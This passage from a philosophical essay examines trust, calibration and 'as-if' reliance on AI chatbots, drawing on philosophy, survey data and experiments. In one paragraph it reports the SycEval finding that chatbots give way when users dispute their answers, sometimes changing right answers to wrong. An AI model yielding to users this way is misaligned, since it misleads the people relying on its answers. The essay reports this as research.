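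Dorsch and Deroy restrict their proposal to systems trained on data with a ground truth, meaning a known right answer for each case. Their own example meets this condition imperfectly, since an agency's later involvement with a family isn't the same as harm to a child. General chatbots are further from meeting it. A developer could measure how often a chatbot gives the right filing date, but no single score covers tax dates, recipes and advice about a divorce. Even with a score for tax questions in general, the translator would not know how far to rely on the answer about her year abroad.

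*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) also starts from reliance but gives trust a role within it. According to Ferrario, people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is appropriate if the user follows the system when it is right and her own judgment when it is wrong. It is efficient if it doesn't waste her time and effort, and calibrated if it results from what the system can actually do.

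Ferrario links trust to how efficiently a person relies on a system. He treats it as a quantity that every act of reliance has to some degree. Trust rises when the user devotes fewer resources to monitoring, becomes more confident that the system will succeed, or expects a larger gain. In his example, a lung specialist called Bob and his colleagues use an AI system to read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. They all follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob reads the technical documentation each time, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface, so Ferrario says that Bob trusts the system less than his colleagues do.

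This account has advantages over a strict opposition between trust and monitoring. A hospital's rules may require Bob to check every result, but his trust can still grow because his confidence can, and the same would be true of Kelsall's regulator. The account also explains how checking can lead to trust. The hours Bob spends on the technical interface lower his trust for the moment, but what he learns may give him good reason to check less later.

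This account attributes trust too easily. If all reliance includes some trust, the translator trusted the chatbot a little on the first evening, and her sincere denial was false. Her trust would also count as higher in any year when she was too busy to ring the tax office, although she had learned nothing new about the chatbot. Ferrario acknowledges that people can place high trust in something without good reason, and he relies on his third expectation, calibration, to separate good cases from bad. He also says that researchers have yet to test the quantitative framework systematically. For as-if reliance, it is more useful to treat confidence and monitoring separately, since a person may stop checking without becoming more confident.

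### Deference without trust

A user may also ask how much weight to give an answer without deciding whether she trusts its source. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers systems that are more reliable than their users within some domain. One possible response, which he calls preemptionism, is for the user to set aside her own reasons and adopt the system's answer instead. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed this view for human authorities.

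The argument for deferring to an AI system is based on track records. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average they will disagree about 23 questions, and the system will be right about 19 of them. The user gets 80 right if she follows her own judgment whenever they disagree, and 95 if she always follows the system. If she sometimes follows the system and sometimes herself, without knowing who is right, she can expect a score between the two.

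But she is right on four questions that the system gets wrong. If she could recognise them, she would get 99. This is why she should keep weighing her own evidence, as Lange recommends. On his "total evidence" view, the system's output is one reason among others, often a weighty one. The user should not defer to the system if the question lies outside the domain in which it has been validated, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has reasons of her own that the system has plausibly not considered. For example, a translator may have forgotten to tell the chatbot that she had moved abroad.

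Under Lange's rule, the user should defer when none of these conditions holds, so in ordinary cases his view leads to the same behaviour as preemptionism. Unlike preemptionism, it requires her to stay alert for exceptions, which takes some knowledge of the subject. An experienced doctor may notice that a scan is unusual, but the translator uses a chatbot for tax questions because she doesn't know the rules. Lange concedes that few current AI systems will easily qualify for deference, since they would need sustained accuracy, ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to detect exceptions. He thinks clinically validated systems for reading medical images come close.

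In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2026), Lange extends the view to a case where he thinks trust is out of place. He is replying to Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues, who argue in *Human-Like Epistemic Trust?*, as he reports it, that a chatbot used in psychotherapy cannot meet the conditions for epistemic trust, roughly the trust we place in someone as a source of knowledge. Lange agrees, but patients will treat the chatbot's statements as reasons anyway, so someone has to tell them how much weight to give those reasons. He answers that the weight should be proportional to the chatbot's demonstrated reliability and depend on the context. Full deference would be especially bad here, because therapy is supposed to develop patients' ability to understand themselves and think critically, and a patient who just adopts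 the chatbot's view of her practises neither.

This position comes closest to deliberate as-if reliance, since it shows how a person can act reasonably on a source she doesn't trust. One objection is that therapy offers few ways to demonstrate reliability, because whereas a tax office can confirm a date, nobody holds the correct answer to why a patient keeps quarrelling with her sister. Lange raises another objection, that users tend to attribute more human qualities to a chatbot the longer they talk to it. He leaves open whether their deference will stay in proportion or drift towards quasi-trust. Someone who began by weighing the chatbot's remarks might end up confiding in it as she would in a friend, though its reliability had not changed.

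### Trust that depends on the system

In all these positions, what the user should do depends on what the system can do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by this dependence. They start from Hawley's idea of trust as a belief in a commitment, but replace the commitment with a "contract", a function that the system is supposed to perform. A system is trustworthy, as Ferrario summarises them, if and only if it works as it is supposed to in its context of use. A user's trust in the system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether her trust would fall if the system became worse at keeping the contract.

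Leo, a hypothetical user, believes whatever his chatbot tells him, and it happens to be right 99% of the time on the questions he asks. His trust is well-grounded, because the system is trustworthy, but it is not justified, because he has no reasons for it. It also fails the causal test. If the developer replaced the model with one that was right 70% of the time, Leo would still believe everything it told him, and he would act on about 30 wrong answers in every hundred instead of one.

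Leo's present risk is as low as a careful user's, but he has no way of knowing that or of keeping it low. He would have trusted the 70% system just as readily if he had found it first, so the possibility of a worse system matters even while he is doing very well.

Leo would be safer if a competent tester withdrew every chatbot that fell below 99%. Shoppers rely on supermarket food in roughly this way. Leo's trust would still not depend on a chatbot's quality, but he would never end up relying on a bad one. If he knew about the tester and would stop trusting a chatbot that failed the tests, his trust would also become warranted. Users don't have to check a system themselves, as long as their trust depends on somebody's checking.

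A person can also have good reasons for trust that lacks the right cause. A woman might test a chatbot carefully on her own kind of question for months, and then the developer might replace the model overnight with a worse one and tell nobody. The next morning, her evidence still justifies her trust, but that trust is no longer well-grounded, and it won't respond to the change until someone notices an error. Calling her unreasonable would be harsh, but on the causal definition her trust in the new model is not warranted, because the old model's performance caused it.

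The causal test doesn't specify how large a change in reliability the user must be able to notice. A person who would notice a fall from 99% to 60% might miss a fall to 95%. It seems best to say that trust can be more or less sensitive to reliability, and that how sensitive it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user. Four extra errors in a hundred answers hardly matter for recipe ideas, but they may matter a great deal for drug doses.

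A system's trustworthiness can affect a user's mind only through what she perceives. Everett and colleagues therefore separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. They point out that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, and that people form impressions of AI from limited information that may have little to do with its quality. Observers even disagree about how accurate the same system is. Ferrario accordingly tightens the causal condition by requiring that reliance result from an appropriate assessment of the system's capabilities. This excludes a user whose trust follows the system's quality by some accidental path, and it brings the causal definition closer to the demand for good reasons.

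These points suggest that the translator's trust would be warranted if she had good reasons to expect correct answers and would lose her confidence if those reasons failed. She could meet both conditions without understanding how a language model works. Someone who claims to trust a chatbot because of its record, but would ignore a string of errors, doesn't trust it for that reason.

### Calibration

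Whether trust is warranted depends on its basis, while calibration concerns how much a person trusts. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), defined calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". To compare trust with capability, we need to put them on one scale, most simply by treating trust as the probability a person gives to the system being right. If the system is right 70% of the time, someone who puts that probability at 90% overtrusts it by 20 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 50% undertrusts it by 20. This comparison makes sense for predictive trust but not for confidence in a machine's goodwill, because there is no measured capability to compare that confidence with.

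Trust that matches a system's overall accuracy can still be too low for some questions and too high for others. Suppose the translator asks equal numbers of questions about ordinary filing dates and about her year abroad. The chatbot is right 98% of the time on the ordinary dates and 60% of the time on her year abroad, which averages 79%. If she gives every answer a 79% chance of being right, her trust matches the average, but she undertrusts the answers about ordinary dates by 19 points and overtrusts the answers about her year abroad by the same amount.

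Lee and See used two further terms to deal with this. One is *specificity*, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system, or to a particular time. The translator's trust has no specificity because she uses one figure for everything. It would have good specificity if she trusted the chatbot on ordinary dates but rang the tax office about the year abroad, and if she reconsidered her trust after each new version.

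*Resolution* is how finely a user's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If three chatbots are right 60%, 80% and 98% of the time, a user with high resolution might put them at 62%, 79% and 96%. A user with low resolution might put them at 79%, 80% and 81%, so his trust barely changes despite large differences in quality. He would still appear perfectly calibrated in a study that gave him only the middle chatbot, because he is exactly right about that one.

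Leo is an extreme case of this. His near-certainty almost exactly matches the accuracy of a system that is right 99% of the time, but his trust has no resolution or specificity, because he would be as sure of any chatbot on any subject. A single comparison of his trust with the system's accuracy would miss this, but measuring resolution and specificity would reveal it.

Trust can have high resolution without being warranted. Suppose a user trusts each new model more than the last because the advertising is more impressive, and each new model really is better. Her trust follows the models' quality closely, but if one release were worse and came with equally good advertising, her trust would still go up. A researcher who only recorded her trust and the models' accuracy over several years of improvement would see excellent calibration. To find out that the advertising was responsible, the researcher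 would have to vary accuracy and advertising separately, for example by giving her a deliberately weakened model with the same advertising.

### Accepting the right answers

How often a user accepts a system's answers can be a misleading measure of her calibration, though it is easier to observe than the probability she assigns to each answer being right. Suppose Ines and Karl get the same 100 answers from a chatbot, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each accepts 80 and rejects 20. Their acceptance rates match the chatbot's accuracy exactly, whichever answers they accepted.

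Ines knows the subject and accepts exactly the 80 right answers. Karl can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so his choices are effectively random. On average he accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 16 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 4 |
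| Appropriate decisions in 100 | 100 | 68 |

By Ferrario's standard, all of Ines's decisions are appropriate. Karl acts on 16 wrong answers, which is overreliance, and rejects 16 right ones, which is underreliance. His caution leaves him with fewer appropriate decisions than the 80 he would have made by accepting everything. If he looks up the correct answer each time he rejects one, he ends with 84 correct answers, but he makes 20 checks to catch four errors.

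Ferrario's standard for a decision is whether the answer turned out to be right, which the user usually can't know when she decides. That standard is useful to experimenters, who know the right answers, but it is an unfair way to judge a person. Someone who acts on an answer that was 99% likely to be right has not made a mistake merely because it turned out to be wrong. It is therefore better to define overreliance as acting on an output that one should have rejected or checked, given what one could have known at the time.

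Whether the translator should have checked depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose a wrong filing date would cost her £100 and calling the tax office would take £10 worth of her time. For an ordinary date with a 2% chance of error, her expected loss from not checking is £2, so she may reasonably skip the call. For the year abroad, with a 40% chance of error, her expected loss is £40, so she should call.

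On this definition, overreliance and overtrust can each occur without the other. The translator may correctly judge that the answer about her year abroad has a 60% chance of being right, and still act on it without checking because she can't bear to wait on hold. Her trust is well calibrated, but she overrelies. Leo would badly overtrust the 70% chatbot if he moved to it. But if he used it only to settle friendly arguments about old films, he would seldom overrely, because hardly any of his questions would be worth checking.

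## Why use is poor evidence of trust

If someone says she doesn't trust a chatbot but keeps acting on its answers, her use is poor evidence that she trusts it more than she admits. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, made this inference about British institutions. Newspapers were then reporting a crisis of trust, because people kept telling pollsters that they distrusted companies, politicians and hospitals. O'Neill pointed out that the same people drank the tap water, took the medicines and were cross when hospitals delayed their operations.

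O'Neill considered the reply that people who say they mistrust something use it only because they have no choice, and found it unconvincing in most cases. People who seriously mistrust tap water can boil it, buy bottled water or use purification tablets, and those who mistrust the drug companies can refuse their products, though not many do. She thought that when people have options, what they spend their money on shows whether they really mistrust something. But she conceded that their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust when they have no options. That leaves only what they say, which she thought unreliable because people can profess mistrust without changing how they live.

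MacKenzie and Moore reply that such people may be telling the pollsters the truth while acting as if they trust. They credit O'Neill with seeing that some people have no choice, but say she overlooks people who have one and still act as if they trust. Such people may be unsure what to believe, or may think that acting on their distrust would be too burdensome. MacKenzie and Moore claim only that O'Neill's evidence doesn't rule out a crisis of trust, and they don't claim to know whether there was one.

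Use is poor evidence of trust because people may keep using something they distrust when the alternative is too expensive. Suppose bottled water would cost a household £300 a year. If the household keeps drinking tap water, we learn only that avoiding tap water is worth less than £300 a year to it. It may have complete confidence in the water company, or a nagging doubt that isn't worth £300. O'Neill's test detects distrust only when it is strong enough to make people pay for the alternative.

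### What the surveys measure

Surveys about AI now show the same pattern that O'Neill saw in polls about institutions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults on 19–23 March 2026. In the survey, 51% said they had used AI tools for "researching topics you are curious about". When asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI, 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever.

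A year earlier, the figure for research was 37%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,562 adults on 3–7 April. Trust was almost the same, with 22% giving one of the two higher answers. Part of the rise in use may be due to slight differences between the two surveys' questions about it. In 2025, the interviewers skipped people who had already said they never used AI tools and read out a different list of activities.

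The 51% and 76% add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults have used AI for research while trusting its information only some of the time or hardly ever. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking", but what these people say and do need not be contradictory.

Some people may use AI without relying on it. Someone who once asked a chatbot about Roman cookery out of curiosity, and did nothing with the answer, counts as having used AI for research.

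Others may trust the particular answers they act on. O'Neill noticed that people who answer pollsters average over many judgements. O'Neill might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and a single answer about doctors would hide the difference. Similarly, someone may think AI is right about 60% of the time overall but use it only to convert recipes from ounces to grams, which she is sure it does correctly. She can truthfully tell a pollster that she trusts AI only some of the time while trusting every answer she uses.

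The rest may be relying on answers they doubt, which is as-if reliance. We can't tell from the poll how many people are in each group, because it didn't cover what they did with the answers or how sure they were of them.

People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In a 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 43% of people who used AI tools very often trusted the information most or almost all of the time, compared with 23% of those who used them sometimes and 11% of those who never did. Very frequent use is therefore some evidence that a person trusts AI, but not enough to assume it, since 55% of these heavy users trusted AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Only about 250 respondents were heavy users, so their percentages are rough. The poll also doesn't show which came first, the trust or the use.

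Other surveys ask about AI in general, so they measure trust in an answer even less directly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted on 17–23 February 2026. About half used chatbots, including roughly a quarter who used them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the overall share as 49%, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between. Four in ten respondents expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and about six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults both to use AI and to expect harm from it.

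Polling by AP-NORC (2026) similarly found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while 52% expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade and 14% expected more good than harm. (Pew's figure for daily use is about twice as high, so even the amount of use reported seems to depend on how pollsters ask.) However, people can expect AI to do harm without doubting its answers. A person may even fear for her job because she thinks AI's answers are good.

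People can also trust the same chatbot for one purpose but not for another. In a survey of 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that nearly everyone who used chatbots for health information thought it at least somewhat helpful, but these users were split on whether they felt comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Users who found the information helpful didn't necessarily believe it, since a list of possible causes can help a patient prepare for an appointment even if she doesn't believe any of them.

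People hardly have a choice about some uses of AI. Six in ten of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Search engines show these summaries without being asked, so reading one is more a default than a deliberate choice.

Avoiding AI is poor evidence of distrust for similar reasons. Most people who don't use chatbots told Pew that possible inaccuracies were part of the reason, so some do act on their doubts, as O'Neill would expect. But the most common major reason, which six in ten gave, was lack of interest, and people who aren't interested in chatbots may have no opinion about their answers.

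### How experiments measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. They measure reliance by recording whether participants accept an AI system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that scored people's reliance against whether the advice was correct. In most of them, participants answered a question, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer. In a few, they saw the question and the advice together.

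The order of answer and advice matters because people often agree with advice they haven't followed. Suppose a participant answers 100 questions alone and agrees with the system on 70. After seeing the system's answers, she switches to them on 15 of the remaining 30. Her final answers match the system's 85% of the time, but she followed its advice in only half of the cases where it could have changed her mind. If she had seen the advice from the start, the experimenter would know only the 85% figure.

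Even switching doesn't measure trust. Suppose Nadia takes a quiz on ancient history with four possible answers to each question. She knows nothing about the subject, so she expects to get 25% right by guessing, and she thinks the AI assistant is right 40% of the time. Her best strategy is to adopt all its answers, although she expects most of them to be wrong. A historian takes the same quiz. She is right 98% of the time and thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, she is far more likely to be right, so she never switches. An experimenter who used switching to measure trust would conclude that Nadia trusts the assistant completely and the historian not at all, even though the historian thinks it is much more accurate than Nadia does.

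*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes research that explains this difference. According to that work, people decide whether to rely on a system by considering how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right without it, and what they stand to gain or lose. Only the first of these concerns trust in the system. Nadia relies on the assistant because she has so little confidence in herself.

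Some researchers call reliance "demonstrated trust", which makes it easier to mistake use for trust. Raees and Papangelis report this term alongside "perceived trust", which refers to what people say in questionnaires. By this definition, the translator demonstrated trust when she copied the filing date into her calendar, whatever she thought of the chatbot. Researchers who use the term this way assume that reliance shows trust, which their experiments should test.

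Using a questionnaire instead of observing reliance causes different problems. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, accepting its correct advice and rejecting the rest. A rating at the end of a session is a single judgement of the whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each answer. Ines, who accepted only the right answers, and Karl, who couldn't tell them from the wrong ones, might both give the same chatbot five out of seven. A designer who raised that rating to six wouldn't know whether anyone's decisions had improved.

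Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behavior, regardless of the attitude behind it. They used language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequately checking, supervising or questioning it. Investigators can often establish that nobody checked, even when they can't find out what anybody believed. But Ibrahim and colleagues also describe overreliance as the result of excessive trust, which seems too narrow because, as they note, people also rely on AI to save time and effort.

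### Students who rely on what they distrust

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found people who said they relied heavily on AI but doubted its answers. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some explanations were correct and others contained common misconceptions. The students first saw the pairs without labels, and later with labels that were sometimes accurate and sometimes swapped. Each time, they chose an explanation, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and talked through their reasons.

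The students trusted teaching assistants, who had taught the material before and knew where people struggled, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought less of AI, which they said made things up and was weak at mathematics, but used it a great deal. One student said she could consult it without anyone judging her, "so I use it way more than I probably should". Another said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

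The second student had no alternative at that hour, so O'Neill's caveat applies. The first student could have gone to a teaching assistant whom she trusted more, but she chose the source she trusted less to avoid embarrassment. O'Neill's argument implies that people with options will avoid what they seriously mistrust, but this student reports doing the opposite. MacKenzie and Moore's account fits her better, since she was unwilling to accept the social consequences of acting on her distrust.

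Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. A study of eight volunteers from one discipline can't establish that. It also relied on what the students said about their habits, without observing them use AI in their own coursework, and people who feel they ought to distrust AI may exaggerate their doubts to a researcher. Still, the interviews give a plausible reason why low trust and heavy use can go together. If these students describe themselves correctly, a more accurate chatbot might raise their trust without changing how much they use it. They might use AI less if they could ask a teaching assistant questions anonymously, even if they trusted AI as much as before.

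### Telling trust from as-if reliance

A single act of reliance is consistent with many states of mind, so we learn more from how a person behaves across different situations, such as whether she checks an answer when checking is easy. Suppose the translator can check the filing date on the tax office's website, which would take time she values at 10p, and a wrong date would cost her £100. Skipping the check makes sense only if she thinks the chance of error is below 0.1%, because 0.001 × £100 = 10p. If she skips it, she is either almost certain of the date or not thinking about the risk. Skipping a slow or difficult check shows very little about how far she trusts the answer.

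Wanting a human to check an AI's work is weaker evidence of distrust than it may seem. In 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people whom they would want to read their medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% preferred a combination of both, and 3% wanted to rely on AI alone. A Quinnipiac computer scientist took this as a sign of low trust in AI. But a patient who accepted that the AI was more accurate might still want both, because two readers who make different mistakes can catch more together than the better one would alone.

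Another useful test is whether a person switches when she gets an equally easy alternative. The students' university could try this by letting them ask teaching assistants questions anonymously at any hour. If a student switched at once, her earlier use of AI was probably due more to convenience than to trust, though this isn't conclusive because people also leave sources they trust for ones they trust more. Staying with the chatbot would be stronger evidence, because neither embarrassment nor the late hour could then explain her choice.

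A third observation is how her behaviour changes as the stakes rise. Since checking is worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeds its cost, the point at which she starts to check gives an estimate of her trust. If a phone call costs her £10 worth of time, and she begins to call once a mistake would cost more than £100, she is treating the chance of error as about 10%. If she doesn't call until a mistake would cost £5,000, she is treating it as about 0.2%. In general,

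implied chance of error = cost of checking / loss at which checking begins

The estimate assumes that the check would reveal any error, that she minds losses in proportion to their size, and that she has noticed the stakes. If she never checks, however much depends on the answer, she probably either trusts the system very highly or isn't thinking about whether to check.

A user's response to failure can help distinguish as-if reliance from those two explanations. Someone who trusted the chatbot will be surprised by a wrong date and should lower her opinion of the chatbot considerably, while someone who knowingly acted on answers she doubted may be annoyed but should not be surprised. An experimenter could ask participants how likely they think an error is, plant one, and then see whether they change how they use the system. One failure proves little, though, because a calm person may be very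 surprised without showing it.

None of these observations is enough by itself to distinguish a trusting user from an unreflective one. Researchers also have to ask users what they think, ideally about a particular answer when they act on it.

Behaviour can reveal trust when we see enough of it, but the mere fact that someone uses AI reveals little. O'Neill's argument gets much of its force from the thought that behaviour reveals a person's real attitude and that what she says about it is only talk. O'Neill is right that professing distrust is easy, but people act on their beliefs together with their aims and the options open to them. If we know only that Albert and a trusting customer both paid the roofers' deposit, we can't tell how likely either of them thought the roofers were to fail. We can get closer by varying how hard it is to check, what the alternatives are and how much is at stake,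 as the four observations do.

The opposite error is to assume that people who say they distrust AI are careful with it. When Quinnipiac University found in 2025 that three-quarters of Americans trusted AI information only some of the time or hardly ever, one of its computer scientists called the result reassuring because he thought it showed "a healthy amount of skepticism" among people who use AI for research. But the pollsters hadn't asked whether they checked anything. People who doubt an answer have a reason to check it, but they may be too busy, lack the knowledge or, like the translator by her third year, not think to check when they act on it. To find out how careful users are, a pollster would have to ask about the last answer they acted on and what they did to confirm it.

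## Does being relied on make an AI system more reliable?

Albert's roofers might do better work because he is counting on them. Philosophers and economists call this disposition "trust-responsiveness". Modern economies depend on trust, yet traditional game theory struggles to explain why self-interested people honour it. In *Trust Responsiveness. On the Dynamics of Fiduciary Interactions*, Pelligra (2010) says trust is therefore still a "conceptual bumblebee", which works in practice but not in theory, and offers trust-responsiveness as a solution.

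If AI systems or their makers responded to trust in a similar way, users could make a system more reliable by relying on it. Whether this would work depends on what the trusted party must be like for trust to make it more reliable.

### How trust can improve a person

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), the political philosopher Philip Pettit attributed the effect to people's desire for the good opinion of others. Suppose Albert pays the roofers while his neighbour looks on. His payment signals to them and the neighbour that he thinks they are honest. They enjoy being thought honest, and they can keep that reputation only by coming back to finish the job. As MacKenzie and Moore read Pettit, the roofers' character need not improve, because he regards trustworthiness as a trait that people can't easily change. The roofers finish the job even though Albert only pretends to trust them and they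 only pretend to be trustworthy.

*Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (Pettit 2004) later made this effect part of what trust is. To trust someone in Pettit's rich sense is to rely on them openly, expecting them to notice and so have more reason to prove reliable. The truster may expect the reliance to motivate the other person because that person is already trustworthy, because they want the good opinion it conveys, or both. Pettit doubted that people who knew each other only through the Internet could reasonably count on either motive, since they can hide who they are.

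The philosopher Victoria McGeer objects that such trust isn't dependable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, she thinks that people who recognise it as a cunning attempt to manage their behaviour will refuse to live up to it. Her objection is stronger when nobody else is watching. Once the roofers realise that Albert is only pretending to think well of them, they have no good opinion of his to lose, but they may still care what the neighbour thinks.

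McGeer's own account, in *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), gives hope the role that Pettit gives to esteem. Someone who trusts with hope treats another person as capable of more than the evidence so far supports. The trusted person may come to see herself the same way and try to live up to that hope. An apprentice whose employer leaves her in charge of the shop for a day may find that she can manage it, and be more confident the next week. Unlike Pettit's roofers, she becomes more trustworthy, but only if she understands what her employer hopes for and can grow into it.

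People extend therapeutic trust to make the person they trust more reliable. Philip Nickel gives the example of parents who lend their car to an unreliable teenager. In *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* (2007), he argues that trusting someone to do something implies regarding them as obliged to do it, and that this can motivate people even without a definite agreement. For this to work, the teenager must be able to recognise an obligation and care about meeting it.

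J. Adam Carter argues in *Therapeutic trust* (2022) that parents who buy extra insurance before lending the car to a young driver are still extending therapeutic trust. He distinguishes insurance, which only limits the damage, from sending a team along with the driver, which makes an accident less likely.

Carter's main example is a woman who goes away for the weekend and leaves her house with her 16-year-old nephew, who has no record of being responsible, even though a dependable friend is available. On Carter's account, the woman aims to build trust by having the nephew do the job well. She fails if he throws a party and the guests steal things. She also fails if he looks after the house perfectly but trusts her more only because he spent the weekend reading false stories about sacrifices she had made for him.

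Carter adds that the trusted person must be open to building trust, both in general and with this particular truster. He imagines Diane, a babysitter who has closed herself off from everyone after a trauma. She looks after the children well, but being trusted doesn't change her distrust of other people. In a variant, Diane is open to trust in general but bears a grudge against her employer. The job makes her more trustworthy but doesn't build trust between them. The size of the task also matters. Looking after a small cactus for a weekend is too easy a task for a teenager to achieve anything, and an enormous project given to a junior employee is likely to end in failure.

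Carter counts the babysitter with the grudge as a failure because he is interested in the relationship. Someone who mainly needs a good babysitter might be delighted with her. Similarly, the translator wants correct answers from her chatbot and doesn't need a bond with it. For her purposes, we need only ask whether reliance can change whatever produces the answers.

*Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a post on the philosopher Mark Alfano's website, describes trust as a self-fulfilling prophecy that can lead people "to become or at least simulate trustworthiness". The effect depends on feedback between the two parties, and the post expresses doubt that anyone can have a trusting relationship with an artifact. But an AI product also involves the company that builds it, which may keep training it on what its users do.

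### The model in a conversation

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In ordinary chatbots, answering a question doesn't change them. If the translator tells the chatbot on Monday that she is counting on it, the same model answers her on Tuesday, unless the developer has replaced it. The product may save a note about her and add it to later conversations, but this changes only the text the model receives. In this respect the model resembles the first Diane, who could do the job without it changing her.

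Her words could still affect the answer she gets on Monday, because a model computes its answer from everything in the conversation. People who write "my job depends on this" on a forum may get more careful replies than people who don't, and a model trained on such exchanges might reproduce the pattern even if it has no desire for anyone's good opinion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, tested something close to this by adding sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to the instructions for a range of tasks. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another, but the models they tested are now several generations old. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, put difficult multiple-choice questions to five models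 and added promises of money, threats, or a remark that the answer mattered to the user's career. These additions made some answers better and others worse, with no consistent effect on the overall score.

Neither experiment tested trust. Telling a model that a task is important differs from telling it that one trusts it and will act on its answer without checking. There seems to be no reliable study of whether saying the latter makes a model more accurate. Such a study would need to compare answers to the same questions with and without the statement, repeat each question many times, and include a control sentence of similar length, since almost any change to a prompt can alter some answers.

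A user can change a chatbot's answer by disputing it. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots gave way in 58% of cases. In about 44% of cases the change turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in about 15% it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The corrections came from the experimenters, who knew the answers and supplied the right one when the chatbot was wrong. The translator can't do this, because she is asking about something she doesn't know. If she has a mistaken idea of the filing date, her objection may replace a correct answer with her own error.

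A developer could build in something that resembles trust-responsiveness, for instance by training a model to look up an official source whenever a user says she will act on the answer. The translator's statement would then improve the answer by giving the model information about the stakes. She could get the same benefit by asking for a source.

### The developer's reputation

Pettit's mechanism has a better chance of working with the developer than with the model, because companies consist of people who can notice that others rely on them and care what those others think. Pettit worried that people on the Internet can hide who they are, but a developer puts its name on the product and would lose customers if it became known for bad advice.

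The developer's records show that the translator uses the system but not that she distrusts the answers she acts on, so she looks the same as a user with complete confidence. She appears to think well of the system without trying to deceive anyone, and the company has a reputation to protect whether or not she believes it is deserved.

But her contribution is tiny. Albert's deposit is a good part of a small firm's weekly income, and the roofers know his name. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users won't become more accurate because one translator has started to rely on it, and if it does improve, she will benefit even if she hasn't been using it. So the possible effect on the developer gives her hardly any reason to take on surplus risk now. Whether reliance makes the chatbot more reliable depends on how the company responds to its users as a whole.

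A company can lose its reputation only over failures that people find out about. Suppose a chatbot makes two kinds of tax error each year. It gives 10,000 people the wrong filing date, and 90% of them find out when the penalty arrives. It also fails to mention a deduction to 50,000 people, of whom 1% ever find out. The first error produces 9,000 angry customers and the second produces 500. If both cost the same to fix, a developer concerned only with its reputation will fix the dates first, although the missing deduction affects five times as many people.

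Independent testers can narrow this gap by publishing errors that users would never have noticed. A professional body might put a thousand tax questions to every chatbot and publish the results, and developers whose chatbots missed deductions would then risk losing customers. That pressure comes from the testing. Reliance adds to it, because more customers will read the results, but doesn't uncover the errors.

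Developers may also care about accuracy for its own sake, as Albert's roofers may take pride in a sound roof. But even developers who care must find errors before they can correct them, and counting satisfied users won't show them where the errors are.

### Training on approval

Reliance can also change a model directly, when a developer trains it on users' reactions. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the first model's weights to make answers with a high predicted rating more likely. The ratings may come from paid raters or from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

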